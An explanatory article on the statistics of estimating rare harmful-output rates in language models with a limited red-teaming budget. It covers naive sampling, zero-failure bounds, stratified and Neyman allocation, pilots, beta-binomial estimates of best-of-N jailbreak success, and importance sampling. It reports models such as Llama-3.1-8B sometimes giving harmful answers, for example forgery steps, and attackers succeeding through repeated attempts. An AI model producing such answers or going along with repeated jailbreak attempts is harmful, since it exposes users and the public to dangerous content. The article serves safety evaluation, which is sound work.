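# Allocating a limited red-teaming budget to estimate rare harmful behaviour rates

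## What is being estimated, and why does naive sampling run out of budget?

The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers often look for inputs that make a model misbehave. When a model misbehaves only occasionally, evaluators may also want to know how often. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request a thousand times and give a harmful answer on the next try. Estimating the frequency therefore requires repeated sampling, and every sample takes computing time. Engineers who study how bridges fail in earthquakes have faced the same problem for decades, and many of the methods come from them.

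In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, how to produce a convincing fake ID or passport. One answer refused outright, while another, to exactly the same prompt, warned that forgery is illegal but then listed general steps. An automated grader scored the refusal 0 and the second answer 0.75 out of 1. The team counts any score of 0.75 or higher as harmful.

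The request in this example is a *prompt*, a fixed input to the model under test. Each answer is a *rollout*. When the model works as an agent, the prompt is a task and a rollout is one complete attempt at it. The grader, which may be a classifier or a person, is the *judge*, and it labels each rollout harmful or not. The *budget* is the total number of rollouts the evaluator can run.

### Three goals

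For a fixed model, sampling settings and judge, each prompt $c$ has a *harm probability* $p(c)$, the chance that a single rollout from it is harmful. The *overall harm rate* is the average of $p(c)$ over a stated distribution of prompts. An evaluator may want the overall rate, the harm probability of each prompt, or only a list of the prompts that can produce a harmful rollout.

Two models can have the same overall harm rate but differ in how many prompts can elicit harm. Suppose both face the same 10,000 prompts. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, while the second always responds harmfully to one prompt and never to the other 9,999. Both have an overall harm rate of 1 in 10,000, but a developer would repair them quite differently.

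The right way to allocate rollouts depends on which of these the evaluator wants to know. Running each prompt once will produce about one harmful rollout from either model. That is enough for the overall rate, which can be estimated well from many prompts with few rollouts each, but it doesn't distinguish the two models. A hundred more rollouts on the prompt that failed would distinguish them, though estimating $p(c)$ for all 10,000 prompts takes many rollouts on each. In a search for prompts that can fail, one harmful rollout is enough to identify such a prompt, and any further rollouts on it are wasted.

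Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about existing tools in *SCARCE*. Automated attack generators show whether anyone can jailbreak a model (trick it into dropping its safeguards), but not how likely a jailbreak is across a realistic population of users. For a single prompt, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, turn the harm probability into a waiting time, the number of rollouts until the first unsafe one. If rollouts are independent, the waiting time follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/p(c)$, so the two descriptions carry the same information. They point out that independence can fail. A regenerated chatbot answer may depend on the earlier ones, and an attacker revises the prompt after each refusal. The formulas below all assume independent rollouts.

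A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives practically every text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking, nearly every prompt "can fail". For one prompt, a request for ways to demean people over their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated the harm probability of Microsoft's Phi-4 at $5 \times 10^{-12}$. They used importance sampling, which draws rollouts from a deliberately altered model and corrects for the alteration. An evaluator who reran the prompt on the original model would need 200 billion rollouts, on average, to see one harmful answer. In practice, a prompt "can fail" if it fails within some stated number of rollouts, and a list of failing prompts means little without that number.

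### The error of naive sampling

*Naive sampling* is the obvious method: draw $n$ rollouts from the model as it is, count the harmful ones and divide by $n$. To see how accurate the result is, write $h_i = 1$ if rollout $i$ is harmful and $h_i = 0$ otherwise. Each $h_i$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent rollouts add up to $np(1-p)$, and dividing the count by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The estimate is therefore right on average, and its *relative error*, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is

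$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

The evaluator should expect to see $np$ harmful rollouts, and when harm is rare, the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on this number. The relative error is 10% with a hundred harmful rollouts and 50% with four.

Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of rollouts needed for a target relative error $\delta$, which is $n = (1-p)/(p\delta^2)$. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a relative error of 10%, that is $0.9999/(0.0001 \times 0.01)$, or 999,900 rollouts. About a hundred of these will be harmful, but each harmless rollout takes as much work to generate and judge as a harmful one. Harm that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many rollouts for the same relative error, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about ten million, the figure Wang and colleagues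 also give. Halving the relative error requires four times as many rollouts.

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, to measure accurately the frequency of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. The rarest behaviours turn up about 500 times in 50 million responses, which keeps the relative error under 5%. Sampling on this scale was feasible because the model had only 0.8 billion parameters, no response ran past 50 tokens (word pieces) and a text-matching rule judged the responses. None of these conditions holds for an agent that works on a task for an hour and needs a second model to read the transcript.

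The accuracy of naive sampling does not depend on the shape or dimension of the failure region, an advantage that cleverer methods at least partly give up. Beck and Zuev (2015) stress this point in *Rare Event Simulation*, where they derive the same error formula for engineering failures. For a language model, this means naive sampling will sample each form of harm in proportion to its frequency, even if the forms are unrelated or nobody thought of them. The evaluator only needs to be able to run the model and a judge.

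### What zero failures can show

Often the evaluator sees no harmful rollouts. The estimate of $p$ is then zero, and the error formula fails because it divides by $p$. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a shortcut for them, the *rule of three*, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If an event did not occur in any of $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$.

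If each rollout is harmful with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ compatible with that result at the 5% level solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the limit is $p \approx 3/n$. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for $n$ above 30, but it is close even at $n = 20$, where it gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%.

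A run of 1,000 rollouts with no harmful behaviour supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate, or about 1 in 333. This bound is weak because a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the same test nine times out of ten.

| True harm rate | Chance that 1,000 rollouts are all clean | Clean rollouts needed to bound the rate at this level (95%) | Rollouts needed for 10% relative error |
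|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3 million | 100 million |

Eypasch and colleagues reviewed published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the highest true rate consistent with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

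The scope of the bound depends on how the rollouts are distributed across prompts. A thousand clean rollouts on one prompt bound the harm probability for that prompt but not for similar ones. If each rollout instead uses a prompt freshly drawn from the distribution of interest, a thousand clean rollouts bound the overall harm rate, although a few of the prompts could still be dangerous. Ten clean rollouts on a single prompt give an exact upper limit of 26% on its harm probability.

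The same arithmetic gives the number of rollouts needed for each of the three goals. Suppose an evaluator has 300 prompts and, unknown to the evaluator, each has a harm probability of 1 in 10,000. Estimating the overall rate to within 10% takes a million rollouts in total. Estimating all 300 harm probabilities that precisely takes a million rollouts per prompt, or 300 million in total. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer to any given prompt, the evaluator may need up to 30,000 rollouts for that prompt, or up to nine million for the set.

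### Ten thousand tries per prompt

Angell and colleagues ran naive sampling with many samples per prompt to find out how much a test with few samples misses. They gave five small, safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse. The requests were used as written, with no jailbreak. Each model first gave one *greedy* answer per prompt, taking the most probable token at every step. It then produced 10,000 rollouts per prompt at temperature 1.0, which samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, for a total of 3.13 million rollouts per model.

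| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful rollout in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B answers five of the 313 prompts harmfully and appears to refuse nearly everything. After 10,000 tries, almost three quarters of the prompts have produced a harmful answer at least once. The two columns also differ in decoding method, so the extra tries may not account for the whole difference. But the share of failing prompts rose steadily for every model as the team drew more rollouts at the same temperature, which a change of decoding cannot explain.

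Errors by the judge are a bigger worry. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of prompts that produce only harmless answers would show at least one apparent failure at this depth. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The same judge flagged harm on only 17.9% of prompts for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that false alarms are not the main source of the Llama figure, though the judge may well make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

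Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B in shallow tests, but on more of them once each prompt had received over 1,000 rollouts. This reversal can happen because a prompt with harm probability $p$ shows at least one failure in $k$ rollouts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which approaches 1 quickly when $p$ is large and slowly when it is small. For example, suppose one model fails half the time on each of ten prompts, another fails once in a thousand tries on each of 200 prompts, and neither fails on any others. With one rollout per prompt, the first model fails on about five prompts and the second usually fails on none. With 10,000 rollouts per prompt, the counts are 10 and 200, although the first model's overall harm rate on these prompts is still 25 times the second's. Which model is safer depends on the evaluator's goal.

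A prompt with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of producing any harmful output in 10,000 rollouts. Llama-3.1-8B produced no harmful output on a quarter of the prompts, but the upper bound on each one's harm probability is still 3 in 10,000. Estimates can be rough even when harm does appear, since ten harmful rollouts in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. A prompt that passes a quick first test but fails a more thorough one is a *hidden failure*, and experiments on another safety benchmark, AIRBench, have measured how often quick screens miss such prompts.

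### Small probabilities at deployment volume

A deployed model receives far more queries, and more varied ones, than it did in testing, so, as Xun and colleagues note, a behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still occur after release. Angell and colleagues give a simple example in which a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and so produces one harmful output a day on average.

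Real volumes are much larger. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an overall harm rate of one in a million would mean at least 2,500 harmful responses daily. A year later, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, CTV News reported.

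That rate has to be an average over real traffic, however, and benchmark figures are not. StrongREJECT, for example, consists entirely of harmful requests, which make up a minority of the messages sent to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues account for this by making the share of adversarial users an explicit parameter of the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in a thousand is a harmful request, that the model answers such requests harmfully once in 10,000 times, and that all other messages are safe. The overall harm rate is then one in ten million, or 250 harmful responses a day at the same volume. An evaluator who got the share of harmful requests wrong by a factor of ten would get the total wrong by the same factor, however many rollouts they ran.

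The harm probability of a single prompt also matters because users can try again. If a prompt has a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, someone who automatically submits it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. This person would barely change the overall rate, which is averaged over everybody's messages.

Direct testing requires too many rollouts at this scale. To be 95% confident that $N$ messages will contain fewer than one harmful response on average, an evaluator needs to bound the rate of harmful responses at $1/N$. By the rule of three, this takes $3N$ rollouts with no failures. For one day of traffic at 2.5 billion messages, that is 7.5 billion rollouts, as many messages as the product's users generate in three days.

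## How should a fixed number of rollouts be divided among prompts?

Some rollouts improve the estimate of the overall harm rate more than others. If a model almost never misbehaves on cooking questions but sometimes does on requests about malware, the thousandth malware rollout still improves the estimate, while the thousandth cooking rollout adds very little. *Stratified sampling* lets the evaluator run more rollouts where they improve the estimate most. Before testing, the evaluator sorts the prompts into groups (strata), using topic labels, a lightweight classifier's risk score or results from an earlier model. The overall estimate is the average of the groups' estimated harm rates, weighted by each group's share of the prompt distribution. Because these weights are fixed in advance, sampling one group heavily does not bias the overall estimate.

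### Neyman allocation

Suppose group $h$ has weight $W_h$ and average harm probability $p_h$, and receives $n_h$ rollouts, each on a prompt drawn at random from the group. A single rollout has standard deviation $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, so the variance of the estimated overall rate is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}.$$

One more rollout in group $h$ lowers this sum by $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$, or roughly $(W_h\sigma_h/n_h)^2$. If that gain were larger in one group than in another, moving a rollout between them would reduce the variance. At the best division the gains are therefore equal, which makes $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$:

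$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\sigma_h}{\sum_g W_g\sigma_g}.$$

This is *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It reduces the variance to $(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h)^2/n$. Under proportional allocation, where each group's share of the rollouts equals its share of the prompts, the variance is $\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2/n$.

If a rollout in group $h$ costs $c_h$, then by the same argument the evaluator should equalise the gain per unit of cost, which gives $n_h \propto W_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}$. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) states this rule for model evaluations in which some labels cost more than others.

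When harm is rare, $1-p_h$ is close to 1, so $\sigma_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h}$. A group in which harm is 100 times as common as in another should therefore get about ten times as many rollouts relative to its size.

If 90% of the prompts in a set have a harm probability of 0.0001 and the other 10% have 0.05, the overall rate is $0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00509$, and the riskier group contributes 98% of it. The standard deviations are 0.0100 for the safer group and 0.2179 for the riskier one, so $W_h\sigma_h$ is 0.0090 and 0.0218 respectively. Neyman allocation gives the riskier group $0.0218/0.0308$, or 71% of the rollouts.

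| Division of rollouts | Share for the risky group | Variance relative to Neyman | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling, no groups | about 10% | 5.3 | 19,500 |
| Proportional | 10% | 5.1 | 18,700 |
| Half to each group | 50% | 1.2 | 4,300 |
| Neyman | 71% | 1 | 3,700 |

The fivefold saving comes from sampling the risky group more heavily; sorting the prompts into groups achieves almost nothing by itself. Giving each group half the rollouts achieves most of that saving, and it requires the evaluator to know only which prompts are risky, not how risky they are.

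If the risky prompts are agent tasks whose rollouts cost 25 times as much as the others, the ratio of risky to other rollouts falls by a factor of 5, the square root of 25. The risky group's share of rollouts drops to 33%, though it still uses 92% of the money.

Neyman allocation canLeave the safe group's own harm rate poorly estimated. The safe group receives about 1,100 of the 3,700 rollouts, and most likely none of them will show harm. If none do, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the group's harm rate, roughly thirty times the true value. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising for one average can leave little budget for groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they recommend a minimum quota for each group.

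A different goal can reverse the allocation. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides samples in proportion to the variance $\sigma_h^2$, instead of the standard deviation, to keep the worst error on any single item small. This rule would give 99.8% of the rollouts to the risky group in the example above. An evaluator who wanted the same *relative* error in both groups would make $n_h$ proportional to $(1-p_h)/p_h$, which would give 99.8% to the safe group.

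*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead estimates how many prompts a model refuses more often than a chosen threshold. Its algorithm spends most of the budget on prompts whose refusal rate could still be above or below the threshold. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed 54–84% less budget than cycling through the prompts in order, for thresholds up to 0.8. This is little evidence of what the algorithm would save in estimating the overall harm rate, which depends on how far below the threshold each prompt's refusal rate falls.

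### The trouble with a small pilot

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviations, which depend on the harm rates the evaluator is trying to measure. Evaluators usually run a *pilot* of a few rollouts in every group to estimate each $\sigma_h$, then use those estimates in the formula to divide the remaining rollouts. When harm is rare, many groups will show no failures in the pilot. Their estimated harm rate is zero, so their estimated standard deviation is also zero, and the formula allocates them no more rollouts.

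In the example, a pilot of 100 rollouts per group finds no failure in the safe group 99% of the time. Giving that group no further rollouts barely affects the estimate, since the group supplies less than 2% of the harm. If its harm rate were 1 in 500, it would supply more than a quarter of all harm, but the pilot would still find no failure 82% of the time, so a pilot with no failures cannot distinguish the two cases. Stopping rollouts for the group would then make the reported rate about a quarter too low, and a bigger budget would not help, because every further rollout would go to the other group.

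The rule can also give the safe group too many rollouts. If that group happens to fail once in its 100 pilot rollouts, its estimated rate is 1%, and the rule allocates it about 80% of the remaining budget.

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that when the pilot stays small while the main experiment grows without limit, Neyman allocation can give a higher variance than an equal split. This is a risk when the groups have similar variances, so that there is little to gain, or when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values produce most of the variance. Rare harm has very high kurtosis. A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.0001 has a kurtosis of about 10,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), on experiments run in two waves, attributes the loss of precision to trusting a small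 variance estimate, not to a large variance in the population, and notes that it can arise with the simplest yes-or-no outcomes.

Morikawa and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They trained a text classifier, divided the test comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence, and estimated its overall error rate from a limited number of labels. The true error rate ranged from 2.1% in the most confident group to 31.2% in the least. The table gives each method's mean squared error, averaged over 500 simulated runs and divided by the mean squared error of Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations.

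| Total labels | Equal allocation | Pilot, then plug-in Neyman | TS-Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.10 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| 600 | 1.17 | 4.73 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 15.73 | 1.08 |

The plug-in rule does increasingly worse than the ideal method as the budget grows. This would be expected if the rule gives some groups few or no rollouts after the pilot, because their error would barely fall while the ideal method kept improving. Equal allocation, which needs no pilot, was never more than 21% worse than the ideal.

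### Allocating when the pilot is clean

The simplest fix is to keep the rule from assigning any group zero rollouts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a floor on every estimated variance and guarantees each group a minimum sample. The floor needs to be chosen carefully, though. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds half a failure to each group's pilot count, a common statistical correction. After a typical pilot, with no failures in 100 for the safe group and five in 100 for the risky one, the estimated rates are about 0.5% and 5.4%. The safe group's estimated rate is now fifty times its true rate, and because the group is large, it gets 74% of the rollouts. The resulting variance is twice the Neyman minimum and 70% higher than with an even split, though still well below that of proportional allocation.

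*TS-Neyman*, the method in the last column of the table, keeps a probability distribution over each group's variance instead of a single estimate. At each step, it draws one value from each distribution, computes the gain from another sample of each group if those values were correct, and samples the group with the largest gain. A group with few observations has a wide distribution, so the method occasionally draws a high variance for it and samples it again. Morikawa and colleagues prove that each group's share of the samples converges to its Neyman allocation as the budget grows.

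They also simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, which is closer to harm testing because the outcomes are binary. With budgets of 100 to 2,000, TS-Neyman's error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Equal allocation was 36–49% worse than the ideal, and the two-stage plug-in rule was up to 38 times worse. In separate tests with continuous outcomes, a pilot of five observations per group was enough to make a plug-in rule work well. But at a 2% error rate, five binary observations contain no errors 90% of the time, so a harm evaluator can't rely on a pilot that small. No group in these experiments had a rate near 1 in 10,000.

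TS-Neyman chooses each sample after seeing the last result, which is awkward when rollouts take an hour and the evaluator wants to run hundreds at once. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) run a single pilot, giving every task the same small number of rollouts, $m$, and pool the results across tasks. They assume that the tasks' success probabilities come from a common beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and infer its mean and spread from all the pilot results. They then calculate each task's expected variance from this shared distribution and the task's own number of successes in the pilot.

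The calculation carries over directly to harm. Suppose the pooled pilot points to a beta distribution with parameters $a = 0.1$ and $b = 19.9$, which has a mean of 0.5%. After $S$ harmful rollouts in $m$, the expected variance of a further rollout is

$$\frac{(a+S)(b+m-S)}{(a+b+m)(a+b+m+1)}.$$

With $m = 10$, this is 0.0032 for a prompt with no failures and 0.034 for a prompt with one. Allocation is proportional to the square root of this value, so the prompt with one failure gets about 3.3 times as many further rollouts as the other, whereas the plug-in rule would give it all of them.

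Shen and colleagues also avoid the bias that arises when pilot results decide how many more samples a task gets and all its samples are then pooled. Pooling skews the average because a task with no early failures is left with an estimate of zero, while a task with an early failure gets more samples, which would correct an overestimate. Their method gives every task at least one fresh rollout, computes separate benchmark averages from the pilot and fresh rollouts, and combines the two using a weight fixed before testing. The combined estimate is unbiased even if the allocation is poor.

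The method was tested on 8.7 million answers from six Qwen models, each of which generated 1,024 answers to each of 1,418 mathematics, science and coding problems. Evaluations were then replayed on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the average variance as a percentage of the variance under equal allocation.

| Average rollouts per task | Plug-in Neyman, tuned in hindsight | Pooled pilot | True variances known |
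|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

Pooling cuts the variance by 12.8% to 33.6%, well short of the 60% possible if the true rates were known in advance. The plug-in rule did tolerably only because its tuning kept it close to equal allocation. With 100 tasks and an average of 64 rollouts each, its best pilot used 55 of the 64. The paper also adapts TS-Neyman to binary outcomes, and this version's error was within two percentage points of the pooled method's at every budget.

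Pooling did worse than equal allocation on only one combination of model and benchmark, the one that most resembles a safety test. In that case, a Qwen model had a success probability below 0.2 or above 0.8 on 96 of 100 mathematics problems. Perfect knowledge of these probabilities would have cut the variance by about 23%, but the short pilot could not rank the problems reliably, and pooling did slightly worse than equal allocation, by up to 2.4%. Reliable ranking is even harder on a benchmark where nearly every harm probability is close to zero.

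Waiting for the pilot also takes time. Shen and colleagues' software starts likely follow-up rollouts before the pilot finishes and discards those the final allocation doesn't need. With an average of 64 rollouts per task, it took 6.6% longer than equal allocation with the same number of rollouts, whereas equal allocation with enough extra rollouts to match its precision took 42.8% longer. With an average of eight per task, equal allocation reached the same precision faster.

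An evaluator can also skip the pilot and get the information from a cheaper model. *Active testing* picks which examples to label so that a small sample estimates performance on the whole pool. In the version by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, a smaller *surrogate* model answers every question ten times. The method measures how much the answers differ in meaning and sorts the questions into five groups accordingly, with one group reserved for questions on which all ten answers agree. It then samples each group in proportion to

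$$N_h\left(\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)} + 0.75\right),$$

where $N_h$ is the number of questions in the group and $s_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The constant 0.75 keeps a group from being starved when the surrogate always agrees with itself.

Across four question-answering benchmarks, the method needed 15–28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision, 22.9% on average. At a budget of 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%. On one benchmark, its error averaged 83.7% of the error from uniform sampling. Proportional allocation across the same groups gave 91.4%, and allocation using the true standard deviations gave 82.8%. These savings count only labels for the larger model, not the surrogate's ten answers per question.

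Liu and colleagues' formula would need a much smaller constant for estimating rare harm. The square root is never more than 0.5, so with the constant at 0.75, no group can be sampled more than 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times as densely as another. In the two-group example, Neyman allocation samples the risky prompts about 22 times as densely as the others. A smaller constant would also require a more trustworthy surrogate. The published tests cover only questions with checkable answers, so they don't show how well a small model's behaviour predicts where a large one will be harmful.

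Still, when failure rates are very low, it is hard to divide the rollouts well without some outside information. In the example, a pilot would need 10,000 rollouts in the safe group to expect one failure, nearly three times as many as the whole survey needs under Neyman allocation. An evaluator who knows roughly which prompts are risky would do better to split the budget evenly between a risky group and a safe one than to use it to learn the exact proportions.

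### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt?

So far each rollout in a group could use a fresh prompt. In practice the evaluator must also decide whether to run many prompts once or fewer prompts repeatedly. Suppose $K$ prompts, drawn at random from the distribution of interest, receive $r$ rollouts each. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the harm probability $p(c)$ between prompts, and $v$ the average of $p(c)(1-p(c))$, the variance between rollouts of the same prompt. The estimated overall rate then has variance

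$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{v}{Kr} = \frac{r\tau^2 + v}{B}, \quad \text{where } B = Kr \text{ is the budget.}$$

For a fixed budget, the variance of the estimated rate grows with the number of rollouts per prompt, $r$, so one rollout per prompt is best. Another rollout on the same prompt reduces only the noise within prompts, while a rollout on a new prompt also reduces the noise from sampling prompts. If the evaluator cares only about a fixed benchmark and runs every prompt in it, the between-prompt term, $\tau^2$, disappears, and the evaluator again has to decide how to divide rollouts among known prompts.

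New prompts usually cost something, however, because someone has to write them and check that they belong. If a prompt costs $c_p$ and a rollout costs $c_r$, the best number of rollouts per prompt is $\sqrt{(v/\tau^2)(c_p/c_r)}$. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this formula to coding problems, with an estimated $v/\tau^2$ of 0.28. Repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 rollouts, and five runs per problem are optimal when it costs about 88. Repeated runs are also needed to estimate how much of the variation lies between problems.

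That variation matters when an attacker can try again and again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the share of harmful requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts. Each attempt samples a fresh wording of the attack as well as a fresh answer, so the success probability $p_i$ of request $i$ covers both. Their *beta-binomial model* has two layers:

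$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad k_i \mid p_i \sim \text{Binomial}(r, p_i),$$

where $k_i$ is the number of successes in $r$ attempts. They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the counts themselves, not to the observed rates $k_i/r$, so that zero successes in ten does not pass for a probability of zero. The chance that all $N$ attempts on a random request fail is the average of $(1-p_i)^N$, which for large $N$ gives

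$$\text{share broken after } N \text{ attempts} \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average, but a thousand attempts per request break 89% of the requests.

The team tested the model on 159 requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per request in each of the twelve combinations to establish the true rates. Their best estimator used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Treating the observed rates as exact gave an error of 12.04 points. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the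 twelve combinations.

In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 4$ and 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. The estimate of $\beta$ was most precise with about five attempts per request. With only one attempt per request, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't be estimated separately, because the results depend only on the average $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is the same for infinitely many pairs of values.

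A different design is better for estimating the overall rate, even with the same parameters. By the variance formula above, 1,000 requests with ten attempts each give 2.7 times the variance of 10,000 requests with one attempt each.

Feng and colleagues also compared designs on the HarmBench data. The table gives the average error of their predictions in percentage points.

| Total attempts | 40 requests | 80 requests | 159 requests |
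|---|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 3.46 (20 each) | **2.98** (10 each) | 3.42 (5 each) |
| About 8,000 | 2.27 (200 each) | 2.19 (100 each) | **2.15** (50 each) |

The paper's text describes the best design in the top row as ten attempts on each of about 800 requests, with a budget near 8,000. But the settings it lists give 80 requests and 800 attempts in total, and the dataset has only 159 requests. Ten attempts per request did best at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, the three designs differ by barely a tenth of a point, and the best one uses every available request.

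Ten rollouts per prompt may be far too few when harm is rare. The attacks were strong in all twelve combinations, and even the weakest succeeded about 3% of the time on average. If the average probability of harm were 1 in 10,000, ten rollouts on each of 1,000 prompts would produce about one harmful answer, which is not enough to estimate how the risk varies across prompts.

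## How does importance sampling make rare harm common enough to measure?

A prompt with a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 yields about one harmful rollout per 10,000 drawn, no matter how the evaluator divides the budget. *Importance sampling* raises that yield by drawing rollouts from a *proposal*, usually an altered version of the model that misbehaves much more often. The evaluator then gives each harmful rollout a weight that corrects for the alteration.

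For a given prompt, let $P(x)$ be the probability that the tested model produces rollout $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the proposal does. As before, $h(x)$ is 1 if the judge labels the rollout harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability $p$ is the sum of $P(x)$ over all harmful rollouts, and multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x).$$

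The last expression is an average over rollouts from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $Q$ and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the *importance weight*. Each term in the sum has expected value $p$, so the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average, for any number of rollouts.

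The derivation needs $Q(x) > 0$ for every harmful rollout the tested model can produce, which is called the *support condition*. If the proposal can never produce some of those rollouts, they drop out of the sum, and the estimate is too low on average by exactly their total probability under the tested model. Language models that sample from the full vocabulary nearly always meet the condition, but a proposal may still give some harmful rollouts so little probability that they are unlikely to be sampled.

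Suppose the harm probability is 1 in 10,000, and the proposal makes every harmful rollout 5,000 times as likely, so that half of its rollouts are harmful. Each harmful rollout has a weight of 1/5,000. If 52 of 100 rollouts are harmful, the estimate is $52/(100 \times 5{,}000)$, or 0.000104. The relative error with 100 rollouts is 10%, and naive sampling would need about a million rollouts to match it.

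### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal produces only harmful rollouts, in the same proportions as the tested model does:

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,h(x)}{p}.$$

Every rollout from $Q^*$ is harmful and has a weight of exactly $p$, so a single rollout would give $p$ exactly. But the formula for $Q^*$ contains $p$, which the evaluator is trying to find. The obvious way to draw from $Q^*$ is to run the tested model until it does something harmful, which takes $1/p$ rollouts on average and saves nothing. Building a harmful rollout token by token is no easier, because the evaluator would need to know, after each token, the chance that the rollout will end in harm. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that computing this chance exactly means summing over all possible continuations. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has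 about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs.

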